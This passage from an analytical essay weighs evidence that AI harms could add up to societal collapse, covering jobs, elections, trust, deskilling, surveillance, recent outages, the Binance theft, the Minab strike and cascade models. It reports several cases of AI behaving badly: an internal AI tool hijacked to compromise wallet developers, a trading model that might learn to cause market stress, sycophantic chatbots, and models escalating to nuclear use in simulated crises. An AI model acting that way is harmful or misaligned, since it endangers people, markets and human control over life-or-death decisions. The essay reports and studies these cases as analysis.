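American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The rate was 3.6 per cent when ChatGPT appeared. In April 2020, during the pandemic, it reached almost 15 per cent, and basic functions did not fail for most people. A rate of 4.0 per cent is far from a breakdown in people's ability to earn a living, though it excludes people who have given up looking for work or stayed at university because they could not find any.

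So far, AI has mostly affected inequality between age groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted how many people they employed rather than their basic pay, so young people who didn't get jobs lost much more than those who did. Women may also be more at risk. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that women hold almost 63 per cent of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs in France, compared with 49.5 per cent of all jobs. But employment in some exposed occupations is growing, so exposure does not necessarily mean job loss.

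*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 per cent less than other graduates and took around ten years to catch up. If AI delays young people's careers in the same way, the harm to them will be serious even though it eventually fades. Firms could also run short of experienced staff in the 2030s because they trained too few beginners in the 2020s, though nobody can measure that yet.

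### Elections

There is no good evidence so far that AI-made falsehoods have decided a national election. Incident databases list many fake videos of politicians, but a fake video may not change anyone's vote. To show that one decided an election, researchers would need to know who saw it, how those people would otherwise have voted, and whether enough of them switched to change the result.

Romania came closest to an exception. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won it. The court cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. But the intelligence files the government released mainly described co-ordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, which do not require AI. Romania reran the election in May 2025 and a new president took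 office, so the country could still choose its government, though after five very disruptive months.

Experiments show that AI can change political opinions under favourable conditions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues asked about 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

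The participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, so it clearly caused the change. But they had also agreed to take part, and in a real campaign few people will sit through an argument with a program that supports the other side. Both parties can also use chatbots, so some of the effects may cancel out. The models relied heavily on facts and evidence, so their persuasion doesn't depend entirely on lies. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a set of experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

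Chatbots can mislead voters through factual errors, even without any attempt at persuasion. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical matters such as how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers say they got comparable results on the ordinary website.

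An error rate of 14 per cent is bad for something as simple as a polling date, but it does not measure how many votes are lost. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 21 per cent of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If each had also asked one question about voting logistics, roughly 3 per cent of adults would have received a wrong answer. Many of them would have found the right answer elsewhere. Random errors also hurt both parties, so they are more likely to stop an individual from voting than to change who wins.

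### Trust

AI might do more damage by making people doubt everything than by making them believe a particular lie. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 34 per cent in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2025.

Most of that decline happened before ChatGPT. AI may have caused part of the last 6 points, but the figure had changed by more than that in earlier years, rising from 32 per cent in 2016 to 45 per cent in 2018. Trust in other people has been steadier. In surveys by the University of Chicago's General Social Survey and the Pew Research Center, 34 per cent of Americans said in both 2018 and 2023–24 that most people can be trusted. If AI was reducing trust in other people by then, the effect was too small for these surveys to detect.

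A field experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to give some of its readers a hard quiz on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. The quiz reduced these readers' trust in the news, including in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. But they then visited the newspaper's website about 2.5 per cent more often than other readers did, and five months later they were slightly less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

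Awareness of AI fakes can lower people's trust and still lead them towards a reliable source. The readers in the experiment were already customers of a respected newspaper, though, and people without a source they trust might stop paying attention. Still, the experiment shows that lower trust in a survey does not necessarily mean people are worse informed.

### Lost skills

People may lose a skill when AI does the work for them, and some direct evidence of this comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

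If AI caused the whole difference, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients. The researchers did not assign AI at random, though, and a change in the mix of patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, so care may well have improved whenever the system was running. The danger is that the hospital copes less well when the system fails, and patients would not notice this loss of resilience while the system was working.

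In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes totalling almost 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils to practise mathematics with or without AI. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. They apparently used the chatbot to get answers and so learned less.

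Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of the answer. These pupils did 127 per cent better in practice than pupils who had no AI, and about as well as them in the exam, so this design removed almost all of the harm. The experiment shows that AI can cause people to learn less, but it lasted only a few sessions, so it does not show that a generation of pupils is losing the ability to do mathematics.

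### Dependence and mental health

Researchers who study dependence by comparing heavy chatbot users with other people can't tell whether loneliness or heavy use came first, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

Fang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a four-week randomised study with 981 participants, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, such as personal or practical ones. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Li and colleagues report that, in the updated results, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these.

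People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may harm people, unhappy people may use chatbots more, or both. Every participant used a chatbot, so the null result applies only to differences between kinds of use and doesn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on how a chatbot behaves and how long people use it. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people talked repeatedly with sycophantic AI, which agrees with users too readily. After three weeks, this had affected where they went for advice and how satisfying they found their interactions with real people. In a week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, people felt less lonely right after using an AI companion. The same person could experience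 both effects, with a chatbot comforting them in the short term but making friendships seem harder work over time.

The most serious allegations concern children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that the company had failed to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, brought a similar case later that year. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families.

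Because the cases were settled, no trial established whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can fail a child in severe distress, but they don't show how often this happens or how many distressed children found a chatbot helpful.

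The American suicide rate fell from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 13.7 in 2024, while chatbot use grew very quickly. This rules out a large effect from chatbots unless something else offset it, but national figures are much too crude to detect a small one. With almost 49,000 suicides a year, 100 additional deaths would raise the total by only 0.2 per cent. Those deaths would be dreadful, but the country's health services would keep working as before.

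### Surveillance

The authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, run a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flags people for the police to investigate. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked government document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the *China Cables*. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, labelled "education and training" in the document, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

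The main cause was the government's decision to detain Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale, not AI. It could have done so with paper files and informers. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app and found that many of the rules were simple, such as flagging a household that used too much electricity. The software let police apply those rules to millions of people quickly.

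The harm to people in the camps was as serious as any in this section, but it did not weaken the state that caused it. Surveillance may even help a government keep order. Beraja and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), found that Chinese local authorities bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that less unrest followed these purchases.

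## Sudden failures that could start a breakdown

Slow harms could weaken a society for years without breaking anything people need, so the trigger premise adds a sudden shock, such as a power failure, a market crash, a war or an epidemic. AI has not yet caused a shock that stopped a basic function across a whole society. The worst cases so far still help in judging the premise, because they show how much disruption societies can absorb and how much of it AI caused.

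The evidence varies in strength. When a harm has happened, investigators can trace what AI contributed. In a near miss, luck or a safeguard prevented the damage, so people have to guess how bad it would have been. Other dangers have appeared only in tests, which can give early warning but leave out many obstacles an attacker would face in practice.

### The outages of November 2026

From 11 to 17 November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott, United Airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US National Security Agency. The FAA's failure did the most damage, causing the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

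The ground stop began with a new router, a device that directs data across a network, at a remote site in Arkansas. Technicians had tried and failed to install it in October. When they returned on 13 November, a flaw in the fibre-optic line made the router hard to configure, but a technician "forced it through", the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The router then sent about 1,000 connection attempts across the network every four to five seconds. Older equipment could not handle them, and radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

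The FAA stopped departures for more than four hours. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, as Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations that day, some for other reasons, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Engineers steadied the network by blocking traffic from two suspect sites, but airlines needed several more days to get their crews and aircraft back into place.

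Neither Bedford nor the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed AI. Microsoft said that a defect in a network fix, not AI, caused its own outage, which disrupted email around the world. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. A separate cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system. Some people feared worse to come, and Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, describes panic buying.

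The NSA outage has the clearest connection to AI, though an indirect one. AI had recently helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to patch them before hackers could use them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly after this patching, including at the NSA. The agency referred instead to scheduled routine maintenance. The outage took down an internal network for classified messages, which is serious for an intelligence agency but did not stop anything that most people need.

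The discovery of the PHP flaws looks more like a near miss in which AI helped the defenders than simply a harm from AI. If criminals had found the flaws first, they might have broken into a great many websites. Outsiders can't tell how near a miss it was, because nobody knows how many attackers had already found the same flaws. AI also helps attackers, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

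### How much disruption societies have absorbed

The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which AI did not cause, shows how widely a sudden failure can disrupt services. The WannaCry program spread to computers in about 150 countries, encrypted their files and demanded payment. Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack disrupted about a third of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care.

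On the first day, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins found a way to stop WannaCry from spreading, and the NHS ended its emergency response after a week. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths at the infected hospitals, although deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and technicians had to restart many by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost their usual systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows software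 was online again after ten days.

Organisations that patch slowly risk another attack like WannaCry, but installing every update immediately risks another outage like CrowdStrike's. As AI finds more flaws, organisations will have to choose between these risks more often, with less time to test each patch. AI could therefore make outages more common even if it never carries out an attack.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 also had nothing to do with AI, but unlike those two failures, it cut off most of a country from something it needed. Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, and with it trains, card payments and much of the phone network. Several people died, some from generator fumes. Engineers had restored nearly all the power by the next morning. The blackout is a useful test of Kasirzadeh's fictional collapse, which starts with blackouts on three continents.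 It shows that a modern grid can fail across two countries within seconds, but also that people can restart it within a day if nobody is attacking it and the equipment is undamaged.

### The Binance theft

The largest recent financial case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies it. Binance's own investigation gives this sequence:

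- June: an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold cryptocurrency.
- September: a fake recruiter offered one of his colleagues a job interview and sent him a coding test that contained malicious software.
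- 20 October: from the colleague's computer, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- 29 October: using stolen credentials, they ran a program that emptied the wallets. The first five took four minutes.

People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the tool was new. He says the rest of the attack used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and that "none of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasises the attackers' use of AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now".

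Both men benefit from their own explanations. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so an attack through a fake interview is good publicity for it. For Zhao, clever AI is a less embarrassing explanation than a carelessly granted permission. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack directly, but he thinks its speed suggests that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence of this, because ordinary programs have moved stolen cryptocurrency quickly for years.

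Segal's account fits the known steps better. The hackers used AI as bait in June and as a tool in October, but any popular program could have served as the bait. How much the tool mattered depends on whether the hackers could have reached the two developers some other way, and after four months inside the company they might well have been able to. Still, companies are giving AI tools access to more and more of their systems, so a hijacked tool could matter much more in a future attack.

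Binance restarted withdrawals of the main currencies within about two days. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The theft did not set off a wider financial crisis. Investors withdrew less than 1 per cent of the money in American bitcoin funds, and hardly anyone relies on an exchange like Binance to buy food or receive wages.

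### Could AI cause a market crash?

A financial shock would be more dangerous if it hit the banks and markets that everyone depends on. The best-documented warning, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, predates modern AI. A fund's trading program began selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices, without regard to price or time. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent before recovering most of the loss within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall. These programs followed fairly simple rules, so the crash is evidence about fast automation rather than AI that learns.

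Financial authorities think AI could make such events more likely. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that many firms could depend on a few AI suppliers. Firms that use similar models and data might also all sell at the same time. In April 2025 the Bank of England said a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and so act to cause it, even though nobody had told it to.

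Neither body reported that any of this had happened. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 per cent of British financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, but AI is changing fast and that figure is now old. The Financial Stability Board found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI, so a dangerous dependence could build up before regulators noticed.

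AI could also cause a market crash even if no AI system failed, if investors decided that AI companies were worth much less than they had paid. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. The five largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made up almost 30 per cent of its value, the highest share in 50 years.

The dotcom crash is a reasonable guide to how bad that might be. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and American unemployment rose from about 4 per cent to a peak of 6.3 per cent in 2003. Many people suffered, but the country's basic functions continued. A crash that also bankrupted large banks, as happened in 2008, would be much worse, so the danger depends largely on how much banks have lent to AI companies and their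 data centres.

### The strike on Minab

The worst documented case in war is an American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces were using Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. With its help they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

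Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

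Everyone who has spoken has an interest in where the blame falls. Palantir and Anthropic sell the technology, while officials who blame AI may draw attention away from the people who ignored the warnings. The explanations are also compatible, because software can work as designed and still present an old record as a current target, which an officer can then approve without checking.

Armies made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps to identify the target. AI may matter most by making more strikes possible. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams working at once could have spent much longer on each. If 1 per cent of targets were mistakes with or without AI, raising the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000 a day would raise the number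 of mistakes from one to ten a day.

The strike clearly caused harm, but AI's share of the blame is unknown. The strike is also poor evidence that AI could trigger a collapse. American and Israeli leaders chose to start the war, and the damage to Iranian society as a whole depends on the entire campaign, including strikes on power, fuel and transport. Supporting that claim would require evidence that AI caused the war to start or spread, or greatly increased the damage to those services.

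### Applying the checklist

The four tests for collapse are scope, depth, duration and reversibility. For the infrastructure and financial cases they give these results:

| Case | AI's part | Scope | Depth | Duration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flights, 2026 | None found | Air travellers across the country | Other transport still ran | Hours, then days of delays | Engineers blocked the faulty traffic |
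| NSA network, 2026 | Indirect, through hurried patching | One agency | Public services unaffected | Offline on 17 November | Restarting systems after a patch |
| WannaCry in England, 2017 | None | About a third of NHS trusts | Most care continued, some of it late | About a week | A patch already existed |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | 8.5 million computers worldwide | Many services used manual methods | Up to ten days for most | Technicians restarted computers |
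| Iberian blackout, 2025 | None | Most people in two countries | No mains power | Less than a day | Engineers restarted an undamaged grid |
| Binance, 2026 | A hijacked tool in one step | One company's customers | Withdrawals stopped | About two days | The company used its reserves |

Only the Iberian blackout meets the test of scope, but it was too brief to meet the test of duration. The cases in which AI played a part were among the narrowest in scope. The Minab strike is also too narrow if considered separately from the war, although the deaths are irreversible.

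AI has not been a major source of large shocks in this record, but the record is too short to rule one out. ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. Even if AI had a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a shock that could start a breakdown, the chance of four years without one would be 92 per cent. AI systems have also become more capable and gained access to more since ChatGPT appeared, so the early years are a poor guide to later ones.

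Most of these failures hit rich countries with spare money, skilled engineers and working institutions. The same failure could do more damage if a country had already lost much of its resilience, or if several systems failed together.

### Nuclear escalation

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could start a breakdown even in a healthy society. If AI made either much more likely, that would strongly support the trigger premise. But the accumulated harms might make little difference, as with the attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

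Nobody has documented a case in which AI brought a country close to using nuclear weapons. The best-known near miss came from an older kind of automation. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

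Petrov had a few minutes to doubt his instruments, and many experts worry that AI will reduce that time. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argue that AI outside nuclear command systems could also push leaders to act before they are sure, by speeding up conventional war or helping one side find the other's hidden missiles. A system like Maven could therefore affect nuclear risk without being connected to nuclear weapons.

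Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This safeguard would rule out letting a machine launch the weapons, but it would not stop a president from relying on a mistaken AI summary of what the enemy was doing.

Tests give some reason to worry about such advice. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. No real lives were at stake and the games started in a crisis, so the figure does not measure how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend nuclear war. But it does show that we cannot assume a model would hold back from using nuclear weapons, as human leaders have since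 1945.

### Biological weapons

The evidence about biological weapons also comes from tests, since no known biological attack has depended on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help in making biological weapons. This is a reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do give such help.

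Most of these tests measure what a model knows, but an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study by the research organisation Active Site, tested practical skill. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of harmless tasks, either with language models or with only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the main tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group got somewhat further on several individual tasks.

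The trial suggests that a lack of practical skill was still a large obstacle for beginners in mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for current ones. The trial also gives little information about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from a model's knowledge. There are far fewer of them than beginners, but a single successful attack with a contagious disease could affect many countries.

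## Whether the harms make one another worse

The AI harms on record are much too small to add up to a collapse, so the accumulation argument depends on the harms making one another worse. The interaction premise is that two harms together do much more damage than the total they would do separately.

Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital would kill 2 people on its own and a flu epidemic would kill 20. If both strike in the same month and 22 people die, the harms have only added up. If 60 die because the hospital can't treat the flu patients, the interaction between the two harms caused the other 38 deaths.

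Harms can happen together or have the same cause without making one another worse. For example, competition between AI companies might lead to more deepfakes and more cyberattacks, but the total damage could still be just the sum of the damage from each. Double counting is another danger, as Bales notes. If unemployment leads to riots, the damage from the riots can count under unemployment or under riots, but not under both.

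The clearest AI example is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas after its introduction than before. If AI caused the whole decline, and lost skill does no harm while the system is running, then patients are worse off than before AI only when the system fails after doctors have lost the skill. An earlier outage would return patients to the care they had before AI, but a later one would leave them with doctors who miss growths they would once have found. This interaction is real, but tiny on the scale of a society.

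### How one failure becomes many

Harms can also grow through a cascade. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average, each of those causes *R* more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the cascade dies out, and the average total, including the first failure, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

When *R* is 0.5, one failure leads to 2 in total, counting the first. The total is 10 when *R* is 0.9 and 100 when *R* is 0.99, and it grows without limit as *R* approaches 1.

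Linking two systems can raise *R*. If each failure in a power grid causes 0.5 further failures in the grid, and the same is true of a telephone network, one initial failure in each leads to 4 failures in total. If each failure also causes 0.4 failures in the other network, *R* rises to 0.9 and the same two initial failures lead to 20 in total.

Engineers use models like this to study blackouts. In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) simulated a test grid with three kinds of failure: broken lines, customers losing power, and parts of the grid becoming isolated. The grid was closer to the critical point when they accounted for how one kind could cause another.

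Slow harms could also matter by raising *R*. If fewer people know how to run a system by hand, for example, each failure may spread further before somebody stops it. In the formula, raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total only from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. The same loss of skill could therefore matter little in a society with plenty of spare capacity but be disastrous in one with very little. Nobody knows the value of *R* for a whole society, or whether a single number could describe how failures spread through one.

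The model also leaves out people's responses. It keeps *R* constant, but the engineers who dealt with the American flight stoppage cut *R* sharply by blocking traffic from two sites. Even blackouts don't always fit the model. In the simulations in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), few blackouts involved a long chain of small failures. Nearly 98 per cent of blackouts on a moderately loaded grid involved a single disconnection, as did 90 per cent on a heavily loaded grid.

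### Linked networks

The best-known theoretical support for the premise that harms interact is *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The paper models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and each of them works only if its partner works and it stays connected to the main body of its own network.

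Removing some power stations at random cuts others off from the main body, so those stations fail, and so do their computers. Losing those computers cuts off more computers, whose stations then fail. The damage passes back and forth until it stops spreading or nothing is left.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that a linked pair of randomly connected networks collapses if each point has fewer than about 2.45 connections on average, compared with 1 for a single network. With an average of 4 connections, a single network keeps a working core until it has lost 75 per cent of its points. By their formula, a linked pair collapses after losing 39 per cent. Just before the collapse, about 31 per cent of the points in each network still work, and just after it almost none do.

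Kasirzadeh cites this result to explain how AI failures could cascade. The result shows that two networks can be much more fragile together than either is alone, but only under the severe assumptions that every point depends completely on its partner in the other network, nothing has a backup, and nobody repairs anything.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, got nearly the opposite result from a more realistic model. They used data on the Polish power grid and added a communications network that let operators see an overloaded line and reduce supply or demand before the overload spread. They knocked out 5 per cent of the grid at random. In two of the model's three versions, including one where a local power cut could disable communications, the grid withstood this better the more closely it was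 linked to the communications network.

The links did harm only in the third version, where a communications failure immediately shut down the local power supply. Korkali and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because engineers design grids to avoid it and install backup batteries. A moderate number of links may be best. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a few links between networks helped each absorb the other's excess load, but too many made large cascades more frequent.

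The effect of connecting AI to everything therefore depends on what happens when the AI stops working. A hospital that uses AI to spot problems early may be more resilient than before if it can still work without it, but a hospital that has to close whenever its AI supplier has an outage is less resilient.

### Many users, few models

When organisations depend on the same few suppliers, their failures can coincide. Suppose each of two hospitals in a town has a 1 per cent chance of losing its systems on any given day. If they use separate suppliers and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If they use the same supplier and fail only when it does, both fail on one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but with a shared supplier, neither hospital can take the other's patients during a failure.

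British finance already depends on a small number of suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of all the cloud providers that firms reported, and the top three model providers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from the June 2026 meeting of an industry group that the Bank convenes, an outage at a supplier could cause problems that spread within minutes, while errors that many firms share could spread slowly and become visible only when someone compares the firms.

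Using several AI suppliers protects a firm better against an outage than against errors that the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

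Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of those rejected everywhere were presumably unsuitable for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. But a good applicant underrated by one model is less likely to find a firm that rates them higher.

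Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The measure exaggerates the similarity, though, because two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had reached that answer in different ways.

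*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related objection that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. This matters for judging whether the models are copies of one another, but less for resilience, because two banks whose models fail on the same difficult day are both in trouble whatever the reason.

There is little evidence so far that shared errors are spreading to people. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch. People's forecasts moved towards the answers the models would give, but this was because both were closer to the truth. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters. People who rely on AI more heavily could therefore still be absorbing its errors.

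In its November 2026 assessment, the Bank of England warned that AI agents reacting to similar information could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank had already judged that several weaknesses, including highly priced AI shares and heavy borrowing by hedge funds, had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. Both are judgments by experienced regulators rather than measurements of an interaction.

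### Four ways to weaken a society's response

Bales relies less on networks than on four ways some AI harms could make a society less able to deal with the others.

The first is a breakdown of the social contract, in which unemployment and inequality lead to unrest and a weaker state. He draws on two books. In *End Times* (2023), Peter Turchin argues that inequality makes more people compete for a limited number of elite positions, and that those who miss out can lead an impoverished public against the government. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes most people richer only if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain, for example, wages barely rose for decades.

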